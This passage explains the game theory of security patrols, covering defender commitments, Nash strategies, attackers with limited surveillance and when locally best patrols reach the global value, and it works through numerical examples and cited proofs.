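| Target 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Target 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The defender's only Nash strategy is to guard target 1 every day, which gives the attacker a payoff of 1 whichever target he strikes. The defender gets 1 if he always strikes target 1, but only 2/3 if he strikes target 2 a third of the time. Even then, the defender cannot gain by changing its patrol, because guarding target 2 would also earn 2/3.

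### Why the best commitment is also a Nash strategy

If the defender's best commitment is a minimax coverage, it is also a Nash strategy, so the defender can use it whether or not the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best commitment is always minimax when each unit is free to leave some of the targets in its schedule uncovered, which makes the feasible coverage vectors downward-closed. They do this by showing that the defender can improve any commitment that is not minimax.

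In the three-target example, the commitment (0.2, 0, 0) leaves targets 1 and 2 each offering the attacker 8, and the defender loses 9. Minimax coverage holds the attacker to 40/9, so it must cover both targets in his attack set more heavily than this commitment does. If the defender starts from minimax coverage and reduces it slightly at these two targets, to (0.55, 0.4375, 0), the attacker expects 4.5 at both.

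The attacker still prefers targets 1 and 2 to target 3, where he would get 4, so the attack set is the same as under the original commitment. But each target in the set now has more coverage, so the defender does better whichever one is attacked. The tie rule again sends the attacker to target 2, and the defender's loss falls from 9 to about 5.06.

The same steps work for any commitment that leaves the attacker with more than his minimax payoff, so no such commitment is the best. The proof requires that the defender can reduce its coverage of some targets without changing its coverage of the others. Fixed schedules may prevent this, and Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with such schedules where the best commitment is not a Nash strategy. Even without schedules, a Nash strategy may not be a best commitment, because a game can have several minimax coverages and some of them may be poor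 commitments.

Dog teams at airport terminals meet the condition. When the units are identical and each guards a single target, the defender's best commitment is also the defender's only Nash equilibrium strategy, except in special cases where the attacker's minimax payoff equals his payoff for attacking some covered target.

Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who does not know whether the attacker can see the odds. The defender chooses its odds, and the attacker observes them with probability p. If the best commitment is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium choice in this game for every value of p, because no other coverage does better against an attacker who sees the odds or against one who cannot see them and plays his Nash mix. In the three-target example, the defender's expected loss is 6 − p, or 5.5 when p is 0.5.

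If the best commitment is not a Nash strategy, the equilibrium of the larger game may match neither. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest approximating that equilibrium by restricting the defender to a finite list of patrol probabilities, but they expect this to scale poorly.

### How often the two solutions differ

The condition does not naturally hold for air marshals, so Korzhyk and colleagues used random games to test how often the best commitment fails to be a Nash strategy. They generated 1,000 games with 10 targets for each combination of schedule size and the numbers of defender units, simultaneous attacks and schedules. The payoffs were random whole numbers between −10 and 10. Units could stay idle but could not cover only part of a schedule.

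For each game, the researchers computed a best commitment with DOBSS, then used a linear program to look for a mix of attacks that would make this commitment part of a Nash equilibrium. The mix could include only targets that were best responses to the commitment, and no other assignment of units could give the defender a higher payoff against that mix.

| Attacks at once | Targets per schedule | Best commitment was not a Nash strategy |
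|---|---|---|
| One | One | never, as the theorem requires |
| One | Two or three | in fewer than 6 percent of games, falling to none as the number of schedules grew |
| Two or three | One to three | in many games, across most settings |

Korzhyk and colleagues find the single-attack result encouraging for air marshals, whose tours mostly contain two flights and who have many possible tours to choose from. However, random payoffs and schedules only roughly approximate a real flight network, where the flights in a tour have to connect. An agency could run the same linear program on its own game to see whether its best commitment is a Nash strategy.

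### When the attacker strikes several targets

With several attacks at once, the two solutions can differ even if each unit guards a single target. The defender may badly want the attacker to avoid a target where a patrol would do little to limit the damage. A committed defender puts coverage there as a deterrent. If the attacker cannot see the coverage, it has no deterrent effect, and the unit is more useful elsewhere.

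Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, one defender unit and two attacks on different targets. Targets 2 and 3 have the same payoffs.

| | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | 3 | −10 | −11 |
| Targets 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 |

The best commitment is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). It makes the attacker indifferent between all three targets, so under the tie rule he strikes targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender never guards target 1 and divides its time equally between the other two. The attacker always strikes target 1 and chooses one of the others with equal probability, and the defender loses 12.5.

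A defender may have to choose between these two coverages without knowing whether the attacker is watching. If the attacker plays his Nash mix without watching, the best commitment loses about 12.8 and the Nash coverage loses 12.5. If he is watching, the best commitment loses 5 and the Nash coverage loses 12.5. In this game the defender should therefore commit unless almost certain that the attacker cannot see the odds.

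Several attacks do not always cause this problem. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the best commitment remains a Nash strategy if the same commitment is best for one attack and for several, and if multiplying the attacker's single-attack Nash probabilities by the number of attacks leaves none above 1. Three identical targets and two attacks meet the second condition, because the probability of attack on each target rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

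The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It fails with two attacks in the report's main three-target example, because doubling the probability of 2/3 at target 2 gives more than 1. The best commitment also changes, from (5/9, 4/9, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0). But the new coverage is still a Nash strategy, in an equilibrium where the attacker always strikes target 2 and chooses target 1 or 3 with equal probability. The defender loses 11.4 with commitment and 12 without it.

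### Attackers who see only part of the pattern

Most real attackers probably know something about the odds, but not the exact figures. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual showing that attackers collect much of their planning information from public sources. They also note that undercover officers are hard to observe, and that an attacker without an insider may decide that surveillance is not worthwhile.

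Economists have long debated whether moving first still helps when the follower sees the leader's move imperfectly. Korzhyk and colleagues trace the debate to Kyle Bagwell, who in 1995 questioned the value of committing to a pure strategy when the follower's observations are noisy. Later researchers found that the leader keeps its advantage if it can commit to a mixed strategy.

In *Security games with limited surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues drop the assumption that the attacker can learn the defender's exact odds. Their attacker instead forms a belief about the patrols from what he observes. The three-target example shows why this matters to the defender. Suppose the attacker watches for 100 days, takes the frequencies he saw as the true odds, and then strikes.

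If the defender uses (5/9, 4/9, 0), the attacker chooses target 2 only if he saw the unit at target 1 on at least 56 of the 100 days, which happens about half the time. Otherwise he strikes target 1. The defender's average loss is about 6.5, more than the 5 she loses to an attacker who knows the exact odds or the 6 she loses to one who sees nothing and plays his Nash mix.

A slightly larger margin helps. With (0.6, 0.4, 0), the attacker sees the unit at target 1 on at least 56 days about 82 percent of the time, and the defender's average loss falls to about 5.7. Against an attacker who knows the exact odds, the defender loses 5.4 with the same coverage. The larger margin therefore adds 0.4 to the loss against him but saves about 0.8 against the attacker who watches for 100 days. The margin in (0.56, 0.44, 0), less than half a percentage point, is enough only if the attacker knows the odds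 almost exactly.

The attacker also chooses how long to watch. In *Security games with surveillance cost and optimal timing of attack execution*, An, Brown and colleagues point out that attackers may act on partial knowledge because surveillance is costly, and study when an attacker should stop watching and strike.

The defender can also influence what the attacker sees. Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, let the defender disguise some of its units, as a police force does with plain-clothes officers. They prove that either secrecy or public commitment can be better, depending on the payoffs. Some forces use both at once, combining uniformed patrols with hidden ones. *Computing equilibria with partial commitment* introduces solution concepts for such cases, where an attacker can learn the probabilities of some of the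 defender's actions but not others.

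## What is a locally best commitment, and why do leader-follower games often have bad ones?

The linear programs for finding the defender's best commitment check every response the attacker might make, so they need the attacker's payoffs. A defender who doesn't know them could start from its current patrol instead, shift a little coverage from one target to another, and keep the change if the results improve. When no small change improves the results, the patrol is *locally best*. In many leader-follower games, a locally best commitment can give the leader much less than the globally best one.

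### A coordination game with two peaks

In the following game the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| b | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The follower only wants to match the leader, by answering a with d and b with c. The leader also wants a match but prefers the match of a with d. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects a payoff of p from d and 1 − p from c, so it switches from c to d when p reaches one half. The leader expects 2(1 − p) before the switch and 3p after it.

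| Probability of a | Follower's response | Leader expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | 2 |
| 0.25 | c | 1.5 |
| 0.49 | c | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | d, under the tie rule | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | d | 2 |
| 1 | d | 3 |

Suppose the leader always plays b. If it starts playing a one time in ten, its payoff falls from 2 to 1.8, because the follower still answers c and the leader gets nothing whenever it plays a. Every other small change also lowers its payoff, so p = 0 is locally best. The highest payoff is 3, at p = 1, but the leader would have to raise p above 2/3 to do better than 2.

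A leader that starts at p = 0.3 and makes only small improvements ends up at 0, while one that starts at 0.6 ends up at 1. The loss from ending up at the worse point can be arbitrarily large. If the leader got 300 for a and d instead of 3, p = 0 would still be locally best and would still give the leader 2.

### The exact definition

A commitment x is locally best if there is some distance δ > 0 such that no commitment within δ of x gives the leader a higher payoff. The follower plays a best response to each commitment, and the tie rule applies. The commitment and the follower's response to it together form a *local Stackelberg equilibrium*. The globally best commitment is also locally best, since no other commitment gives the leader a higher payoff.

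A leader that learns from experience can rarely tell whether a commitment is exactly locally best. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, therefore define an approximate version with a radius δ and a tolerance ε. A commitment x qualifies if every commitment x′ within distance δ satisfies

leader's payoff at x′ ≤ leader's payoff at x + εδ

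The distance between two commitments is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. For example, moving 0.05 of probability from b to a gives a distance of 0.1.

The allowance is ε times δ because a longer move can be expected to bring a larger gain, so ε limits the gain per unit of distance. Here is how the test works with a radius of 0.1 in the coordination game:

- At p = 0.01 the leader gets 1.98. The best commitment within reach is p = 0, which pays 0.02 more, so the commitment qualifies if ε is at least 0.2.
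- At p = 0.3 the leader gets 1.4 and could get 1.5 at p = 0.25. The gain of 0.1 is as large as the radius, so the commitment qualifies only if ε is at least 1.
- At p = 0.48 the leader gets 1.04 and could get 1.59 at p = 0.53, on the other side of the jump. The commitment qualifies only if ε is at least 5.5.

The commitment p = 0 is locally best in a fairly strong sense, because no commitment within distance 4/3 of it gives the leader a higher payoff, and two commitments in this game can be at most 2 apart.

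### One region for each response

The two halves of the coordination game are an example of a general pattern. Each follower action has a set of leader commitments to which it is a best response. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) calls these sets *best-response regions* and describes their shape. The follower's expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so the commitments at which the follower is indifferent between two actions lie on a flat surface. Each region is what remains after cutting along these surfaces, so it has flat sides and no dents. The regions cover all the leader's commitments and overlap only where the follower is indifferent.

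Within a region the follower's action stays the same, so the leader's payoff is linear in the commitment. At a border the follower switches to another action, and the leader's payoff can jump because its payoffs for that action may be quite different.

In the three-target example, the feasible coverage vectors fill a tetrahedron with corners at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The plane c₁ = 0.2 + 0.8c₂ cuts it in two. The attacker strikes target 2 on the side that contains (1, 0, 0) and target 1 on the other side. Target 3 has no region, so its linear program has no solution.

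The region for target 2 has four corners. The defender gets −9 at three of them, (0.2, 0, 0), (0.2, 0, 0.8) and (1, 0, 0), and −5, the global value, at the fourth, (5/9, 4/9, 0). A linear payoff always reaches its maximum over a flat-sided region at a corner, so solving the linear program for target 2 gives the fourth corner.

Corners also explain why the leader's payoff so often jumps at the best commitment, since a corner of a region is either a pure strategy or a point on a border with another region. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from a continuous distribution. They prove that, with probability one, the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure or leaves the follower another best response that gives the leader a strictly lower payoff. The jump is usually not tiny. If the leader's payoffs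 are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the chance that the best commitment is mixed and the jump is at most Δ shrinks in proportion to Δ/W as W grows.

### Where the bad ones come from

Each region is convex, and the leader's payoff is linear within it. If another commitment in the same region has a higher payoff, moving straight towards it therefore raises the payoff at every step. This means a locally best commitment is the best one in its region, and a game in which the follower has n actions has at most n different locally best payoffs.

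Some games reach this limit. Suppose two people each choose one of ten meeting places. The follower gets 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise, and the leader gets 1 for meeting at the first place, 2 at the second, and so on up to 10. Always going to the same place is locally best, whichever place it is, because the follower goes there too and any small deviation makes them sometimes miss each other. The leader can get stuck at any whole-number payoff from 1 to 10.

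The best commitment in a region can fail to be locally best only if it lies on a border and the neighboring region gives the leader at least as high a payoff there. This happens in the three-target example, where the best coverage for target 1 is also (5/9, 4/9, 0) and the tie rule sends the attacker to target 2. The example's only locally best payoff is the global value.

In the coordination game, the best commitment for response c is as far from the border as possible. The leader's payoff falls as the commitment nears the border because the leader, like the follower, wants to match. Leader-follower games allow this because the leader's payoffs for one response can be unrelated to its payoffs for another.

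In a zero-sum game, every locally best commitment is also the best overall. The follower always picks the response that is worst for the leader, so the leader's payoff is the lowest of several linear functions of the commitment. Suppose commitment y gives the leader a higher payoff than commitment x. Moving a tenth of the way from x to y gains at least a tenth of the difference, and the same holds for any smaller fraction, so x can't be locally best. This argument fails in the coordination game, where the commitment halfway between p = 0 and p = 1 gives the leader 1.5, less than either end does.

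### What gradients can and cannot show

In many optimisation problems, the usual way to look for a locally best choice is to follow the *gradient*, the direction in which the payoff rises fastest, until the gradient is zero. This works in leader-follower games where both sides choose from a continuous range and the follower's response changes smoothly, as in Stackelberg's own example of two firms.

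Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give conditions for a local solution of this kind, which they call a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*. They write them for players who minimise costs. For players who maximise payoffs, the conditions are:

1. A small change in the follower's action has no first-order effect on the follower's payoff, and the payoff curves downwards there, so the follower is at a peak.
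2. The same is true of the leader's payoff when the leader changes its action, taking into account how the follower will react.

The leader's slope in the second condition is a *total derivative*. It adds the direct effect of the leader's action to the indirect effect, which is the effect of the follower's action on the leader multiplied by the rate at which the follower's action changes as the leader's action changes.

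In the example with two firms, the leader produces 2,000 units and the follower 1,000. If the follower's output stayed fixed, one more unit would cost the leader about 1,000, because the lower price would apply to everything it sells. But the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the leader makes. This raises the price by one half on each of the leader's 2,000 units, and the gain of 1,000 cancels the loss. The total derivative is therefore zero, and the leader's payoff curves downwards, so the conditions hold.

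Fiez and colleagues also tried their gradient method on a duopoly in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), an earlier version of the same work. *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria* (2026) uses the total derivative in the same way for nonlinear games.

The smooth definition also differs in how the follower chooses. Fiez and colleagues only require the follower's action to be better than nearby actions. In the definition from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the follower picks the best of all its actions. The second assumption suits security games better because an attacker can be expected to consider every target.

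The derivative conditions fail in games where players use mixed strategies over a finite list of actions, because the first condition requires the follower's payoff to curve and that payoff is linear in the follower's own probabilities. Fiez and colleagues point this out with a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a number, and the follower receives the product of the two while the leader loses the same amount. Zero is a locally best choice for the leader, because any other number would let the follower gain, but the conditions do not hold because the follower's payoff is linear in its own number.

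The jumps cause a bigger problem. In Conitzer's game with Up and Down, let q be the probability of Down. The leader gets 1 − q while the follower plays Left, and 3 − q once the follower switches to Right at q = 1/2. In both cases, the leader's payoff falls by 0.01 for every percentage point added to q.

At q = 0.49 the leader gets 0.51. The gradient points toward less Down, and following it leads to q = 0, which is locally best and gives a payoff of 1. Playing Down one percentage point more often would have raised the payoff to 2.5, the global maximum. A leader that starts at q = 0.51 gets 2.49 and has the same gradient. Following it raises the payoff to 2.5 at q = 0.5, but going any further drops it to about 0.5. The gradient therefore contains no information about the jump.

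Adding random noise to the leader's probabilities and averaging the payoff would smooth the jump, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that this can hide good commitments. In their example, three regions meet at a point, and the leader's payoff there would be 1 higher in one region than in either of the other two. If that region is thin enough, the noise almost never lands in it, so the averaged payoff gives the leader no reason to move, even though a small step into the region would raise the actual payoff. Their own definition avoids this problem because it compares the payoffs of nearby commitments directly rather than using slopes.

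### Why settle for a local optimum

A leader that knows the follower's payoffs has no reason to settle for a locally best commitment, because linear programs quickly find the globally best one in games of this kind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a leader that doesn't know the payoffs and faces a follower who learns slowly. The follower responds to how often the leader has taken each action so far, and after many rounds, one more round hardly changes those frequencies.

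Suppose the leader in the coordination game has played b for 100 rounds and wants to find out how the follower responds to a. It has to play a for another 100 rounds before the average reaches one half. Until then the follower keeps answering c, so the leader gets 0 per round instead of 2, a total loss of 200. After that, the follower answers d and the leader gets 3 per round, 1 more than with b, so it needs another 200 rounds to make up the loss. If the leader had started after 1,000 rounds of b, the wait, the loss and the recovery time would each be ten times larger.

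A leader might accept this loss if it knew how the follower would respond, but otherwise it would give up 200 for a response that might be worse. A leader without that knowledge can more easily make small adjustments to the average and watch for a change in the follower's response, so a locally best commitment is a natural goal. Reaching the global value against such a follower can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of follower actions.

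A locally best commitment may also give the leader more than standard learning rules would. Those rules lead to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a lottery over pairs of actions in which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action before seeing their own part of the draw. In the coordination game, the leader gets 1.2 from the worst such lottery and 2 from the worse of the two locally best commitments. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that in some other games the worst locally best commitment gives the leader less than the worst lottery.

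## Why does a locally best commitment reach the global value in a security game?

In the coordination game, a leader that always plays b gets 2 and cannot reach 3 by small improvements, because its payoff has to fall before it can rise. In a security game, by contrast, covering a target more always helps the defender and hurts the attacker if he strikes that target. If a patrol leaves the attacker with more than his minimax payoff, the defender can cover every target in the attack set slightly more and so lose less whichever one he strikes. A locally best commitment must therefore be minimax, and if it is also conservative, it earns the global value.

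### What the argument assumes

Haghtalab and colleagues work with four assumptions:

1. The set of feasible coverage vectors is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary.
2. The set is convex, so the defender can also achieve any weighted average of two feasible vectors.
3. The set is downward-closed.
4. Each side's payoff from an attack depends only on the coverage of the attacked target. As that coverage rises, the defender's payoff strictly rises and the attacker's strictly falls, both without jumps.

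The first assumption guarantees that a minimax coverage exists. The second is not restrictive, because a defender who uses one roster on 30 percent of days and another on the rest achieves the weighted average of their coverage vectors.

The argument depends more on the third assumption. Korzhyk and colleagues show that it holds whenever each unit may skip any target in its schedule. For example, a unit might cover targets 1 and 2 one day and targets 2 and 3 the next. If it skips target 2 on one day in five, the coverage of target 2 falls from 1 to 0.8, and the coverage of targets 1 and 3 doesn't change.

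The payoffs need not be linear in coverage. To learn the attacker's preferences, Haghtalab and colleagues also limit how steeply the payoffs can change and require that no target's best-response region be too thin. The argument in this section holds without these conditions.

### Trimming a patrol until it is conservative

The defender can trim any commitment into a conservative one, which covers only targets in the attack set. The defender takes the covered targets outside the attack set one at a time and lowers the coverage on each until it reaches zero or the attacker likes the target as much as those in the attack set. With n targets, this takes at most n rounds.

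Trimming never lowers the defender's payoff. Targets already in the attack set keep their coverage, and the attacker's best payoff stays the same. The attack set can only grow, so the tie rule applies to all the original targets and possibly more.

Trimming can even raise the defender's payoff. With equal coverage in the three-target example, the attacker chooses target 1 for an expected payoff of 6.67, and the defender loses 12. Target 3 is worth only 4 to the attacker even without a patrol, so the defender can leave it uncovered. The defender can also cut coverage at target 2 from 1/3 to 1/6, which raises the attacker's expected payoff there to 6.67, the same as at target 1. Under the tie rule, he now attacks target 2, and the defender loses 7.5 while using half of its patrol unit.

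### One number fixes a conservative commitment

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that no two conservative commitments leave the attacker with the same best payoff. To see why, call this payoff w and look at each target in turn:

- If the attacker would get more than w at the target without a patrol, the defender must cover it. Since the commitment is conservative, the target is then in the attack set, so its coverage is exactly what lowers his payoff there to w.
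- If he would get w or less without a patrol, the target has no coverage. Any coverage would push his payoff there below w and take the target out of the attack set, and a conservative commitment does not cover such targets.

The defender can therefore list all its conservative commitments by varying w. Here are some of them for the three-target example.

| Attacker's best payoff | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Units used | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
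|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | target 1 | −18 |
| 9 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | target 1 | −16.2 |
| 8 | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | target 2 | −9 |
| 6 | (0.4, 0.25, 0) | 0.65 | target 2 | −6.75 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.375, 0) | 0.875 | target 2 | −5.625 |
| 40/9 | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 1 | target 2 | −5 |

ORIGAMI moves down this table until the unit has no time left. At each step the attacker gets less, the attack set stays the same or grows, and no target loses coverage.

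The same pattern holds in every game that meets the assumptions. Suppose one conservative commitment leaves the attacker with a payoff of 8 and another leaves the attacker with 6. At any target in the first commitment's attack set, the attacker gets 8 under the first commitment and at most 6 under the second, so the second must cover that target more. Because the second commitment is conservative and has some coverage there, the target is in its attack set too.

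### Why the attacker's lowest payoff is the defender's highest

The defender therefore always prefers whichever of two conservative commitments gives the attacker a lower payoff. The target he would attack under the other commitment is still in the attack set under this one, with more coverage. An attack there would harm the defender less, and the tie rule can only improve the defender's payoff.

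The defender can also find the best payoff using only conservative commitments. Trimming a best commitment doesn't lower the defender's payoff, so at least one best commitment is conservative. Trimming a minimax coverage likewise leaves the attacker's best payoff unchanged. Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that the game has exactly one conservative best commitment, which is also its only conservative minimax coverage.

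The comparison can fail for commitments that are not conservative. Equal coverage limits the attacker's payoff to 6.67, while (0.2, 0, 0) gives him 8. But the defender loses 12 with equal coverage and only 9 with (0.2, 0, 0), because equal coverage keeps the attacker away from target 2.

### Why the attacker's payoff has no false minima

The defender's payoff can jump as coverage changes, which makes it hard to improve by small steps, but the attacker's best payoff has no jumps because it is the highest of several payoffs that each change gradually with coverage. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that it is also *quasi-convex*, meaning that on a straight line between two commitments it never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends. Their learning algorithm, CLINCH, therefore looks for the commitment that minimises the attacker's best payoff.

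When the attacker's payoffs are linear in coverage, his best payoff is convex in coverage. So if no small change to the commitment lowers his best payoff, no larger change does either, and the commitment is minimax. The same argument shows that every local optimum is global in zero-sum games.

Quasi-convexity alone does not guarantee that a local minimum is global, because the function may have flat stretches. Border (2019), in *Quasiconvex Functions I*, gives a mirror-image example for maxima, a function that stays at 0 up to a certain point and then rises. Any point inside the flat stretch is a local maximum, because the function is constant nearby, but the function is higher further along. Border proves that a local maximum is global if moving any part of the way from one point towards a higher one always raises the function. Applied to the function's negative, the theorem shows that a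 local minimum is global if moving any part of the way towards a lower point always lowers the function.

The attacker's best payoff has this property. Suppose commitment z holds the attacker to a lower best payoff than commitment x does, and the defender moves part of the way from x to z. Each target in the attack set of x has more coverage in z, so the move adds coverage there and lowers the attacker's payoff. Every other target gives the attacker less than his best payoff under x, whether the defender plays x or z, and therefore also at any point in between. The move therefore lowers his best payoff.

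The word "strictly" in the fourth assumption matters here. If the first ten percentage points of coverage had no effect on the attacker, a defender with no patrols could make any small change without lowering the attacker's best payoff, although a larger change would lower it.

### A small step that always helps the defender

A lower payoff for the attacker does not always mean a higher one for the defender, as equal coverage shows, so a locally best commitment needs an argument of its own. Let x be a commitment that leaves the attacker with more than his minimax payoff, and let z be a minimax coverage. The defender can improve on x as follows:

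1. Compare coverage in the attack set of x. The attacker gets less at each of these targets under z, so z covers every one of them more than x does.
2. Move a small part of the way from x to z, which the defender can do because the feasible set is convex. Every target in the attack set gains coverage, so the attacker gets less at each of them. If the step is small enough, he still prefers them to all other targets.
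3. Restore the ties. Find the target in the attack set where the attacker now gets the most, and lower the coverage of the others in the set until he gets the same there. The defender can do this because the feasible set is downward-closed. Each of these targets still has more coverage than in x, because the attacker still gets less there than he did under x.
4. The attack set is now the same as under x, but each target in it has more coverage. The defender does better whichever target the attacker strikes.

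These steps work for any small enough move, so there are better commitments arbitrarily close to x, and x is not locally best. Every locally best commitment is therefore minimax. The proof by Korzhyk and colleagues for the globally best commitment does not show this, because the improved commitment they construct may be far from the original.

Step 3 is necessary because an uneven increase in coverage can raise the defender's loss. With coverage (7/15, 1/3, 1/5) in the three-target example, the attacker expects 5.33 at both target 1 and target 2. Under the tie rule he attacks target 2, and the defender loses 6. Suppose the defender takes three percentage points from target 3 and gives one to target 1 and two to target 2. The attacker now slightly prefers target 1, so he attacks it and the loss rises to about 9.4. If the defender adds 1.25 points to target 2 instead of two, the tie returns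 and the loss is about 5.89.

With linear payoffs, the defender can avoid this problem by moving towards the conservative minimax coverage. The targets in the attack set are tied at both ends of the move, so they stay tied in between.

The coordination game has no such step, because a leader that moves away from always playing b lowers its own payoff along with the follower's.

### From a minimax commitment to the global value

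A locally best commitment that is also conservative must be the game's only conservative minimax coverage, so it earns the global value.

In the three-target example, the defender doesn't need to check whether a locally best commitment is conservative, because only one commitment can be locally best. Holding the attacker to 40/9 takes coverage of at least 5/9 at target 1 and 4/9 at target 2, which uses up the whole unit, so the only minimax coverage is (5/9, 4/9, 0). The same holds for any number of identical units that each guard one target, except in special cases where minimax coverage is not unique.

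### The way up from equal coverage

In this example, a defender who starts from equal coverage can reach the global value through small improvements in two stages. First, it moves coverage from target 3 to target 1. Then it moves the remaining coverage from target 3 to targets 1 and 2 in the ratio 4 to 5, which keeps those two targets tied.

| Point on the way | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's best payoff | Attacker strikes | Defender expects |
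|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 6.67 | target 1 | −12 |
| Just before the tie | almost (7/15, 1/3, 1/5) | just above 5.33 | target 1 | almost −9.6 |
| At the tie | (7/15, 1/3, 1/5) | 5.33 | target 2 | −6 |
| End | (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 4.44 | target 2 | −5 |

The defender's payoff jumps from −9.6 to −6 when target 2 joins the attack set, while the attacker's best payoff falls smoothly throughout. The jump is upward because no target leaves the attack set, so the tie rule has one more target to choose from.

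The defender could also move in a straight line from equal coverage to (5/9, 4/9, 0). The attacker would strike target 1 at every point before the last, and the defender's loss would fall steadily from 12 towards 8. At the last point, target 2 ties with target 1, and the loss drops to 5.

Some searches that move in small steps stop before reaching the global value. A defender that moves coverage between only two targets at a time, and keeps only the changes that reduce its loss, would stop at (7/15, 1/3, 1/5). Moving coverage from target 3 to target 1 leaves the loss at 6, because the attacker still strikes target 2. Moving it from target 3 to target 2 makes the attacker switch to target 1, and the loss jumps to about 9.6. Taking coverage away from target 1 or target 2 also increases the loss.

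This commitment is still not locally best, because the definition allows the defender to change the coverage of all three targets at once. A defender who also kept changes that left the payoff unchanged could get past this point by moving a little coverage from target 3 to target 1, and then a little from target 3 to target 2.

### The claim for every local equilibrium

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make a broader claim in their Proposition B.3: in a security game with bounded slopes, every local Stackelberg equilibrium gives the defender the global value, whether or not the commitment is conservative. They had announced the result in an earlier draft.

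The proof first replaces the locally best commitment and the globally best one with conservative versions. Suppose the local one then gives the defender a lower payoff than the global one. By the results of Haghtalab and colleagues, the local commitment leaves the attacker with more than his minimax payoff, and it covers each target in its attack set less than the global commitment does. The defender can therefore add a little coverage to all of these targets together without changing the attack set, which raises the defender's payoff. This contradicts the assumption that the commitment was locally best.

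The increases must be in the right proportions to keep the targets tied, as in step 3 above. The rest of the argument is sound for conservative commitments, but the opening replacement is not always valid for a commitment that is only locally best. The next section gives counterexamples.

The proposition also covers only exact local equilibria, while the algorithm in the same paper finds approximate ones. Under the test with radius δ and tolerance ε, the commitment (7/15, 1/3, 1/5) passes for any radius up to 0.4 if ε is at least 2.5, even though the defender loses 6 there instead of 5. Any increase in coverage at target 2 requires an increase 0.8 times as large at target 1, and the coverage for both must come from target 3, so a total change of δ lowers the loss by at most 2.5δ.

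Ananthakrishnan and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so this tolerance becomes about 0.14. A defender must choose a smaller ε to rule out such commitments, and the number of rounds that the algorithm in their paper needs grows exponentially with 1/ε.

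## When is a locally best patrol worse than the best one?

A locally best commitment earns the global value if it is conservative and the game meets the four assumptions of Haghtalab and colleagues. If the defender wastes coverage, or if one of the assumptions fails, a defender who makes only small improvements can end up far below the global value.

Most of the examples below use a game from Korzhyk and colleagues with four targets.

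| | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Target 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Targets 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1, even when no patrol is there. Target 1 could be a decoy that records how intruders work. The attacker never strikes targets 3 or 4, because he can always get a payoff of at least 3 at target 2. Covering a target still helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so this is an ordinary security game.

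Korzhyk and colleagues use these payoffs to compare best commitments with Nash strategies and to show where a uniqueness theorem no longer applies. The calculations below of how small changes affect the defender's payoff are new, as are the examples with other payoffs.

### Too much coverage at the decoy

Suppose the defender has two units, and each can guard any single target or stay idle. If the units always guard targets 1 and 2, the coverage is (1, 1, 0, 0). The attacker expects a payoff of 2 at target 1 and 3 at target 2, so he strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2.

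No small change to the patrol raises the defender's payoff, because the attacker moves to target 1 only if coverage there falls to 2/3, which makes the two targets equally attractive. Until then he keeps striking target 2, which already has full coverage, so the defender cannot get more than −2. At (2/3, 1, 0, 0) the tie rule sends him to target 1, and the defender's payoff jumps to 29/3. This is the best the defender can do with any patrol, because the attacker would never strike target 1 if its coverage were higher than 2/3.

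The defender gets −2 at every coverage of target 1 between 2/3 and 1, as long as target 2 stays fully covered. All of these commitments are locally best, so a defender who keeps only changes that raise its payoff would never start reducing coverage of target 1. A defender who also keeps changes that leave its payoff the same might reach the jump, but only by chance, because the payoff does not change along the way.

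A defender with a single unit would avoid this problem. Its only locally best commitment would be (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which is worth 9.5. Adding a second unit and posting it permanently at the decoy leaves the defender 11.5 worse off.

### The gap in the proof

This game contradicts Proposition B.3 of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which states that every local Stackelberg equilibrium gives the defender the global value. The game meets the proposition's conditions, since its payoffs have bounded slopes (they are linear in coverage) and the defender can always cover a target less. The proposition also assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but rescaling the game's payoffs to that range does not change which commitments are locally best.

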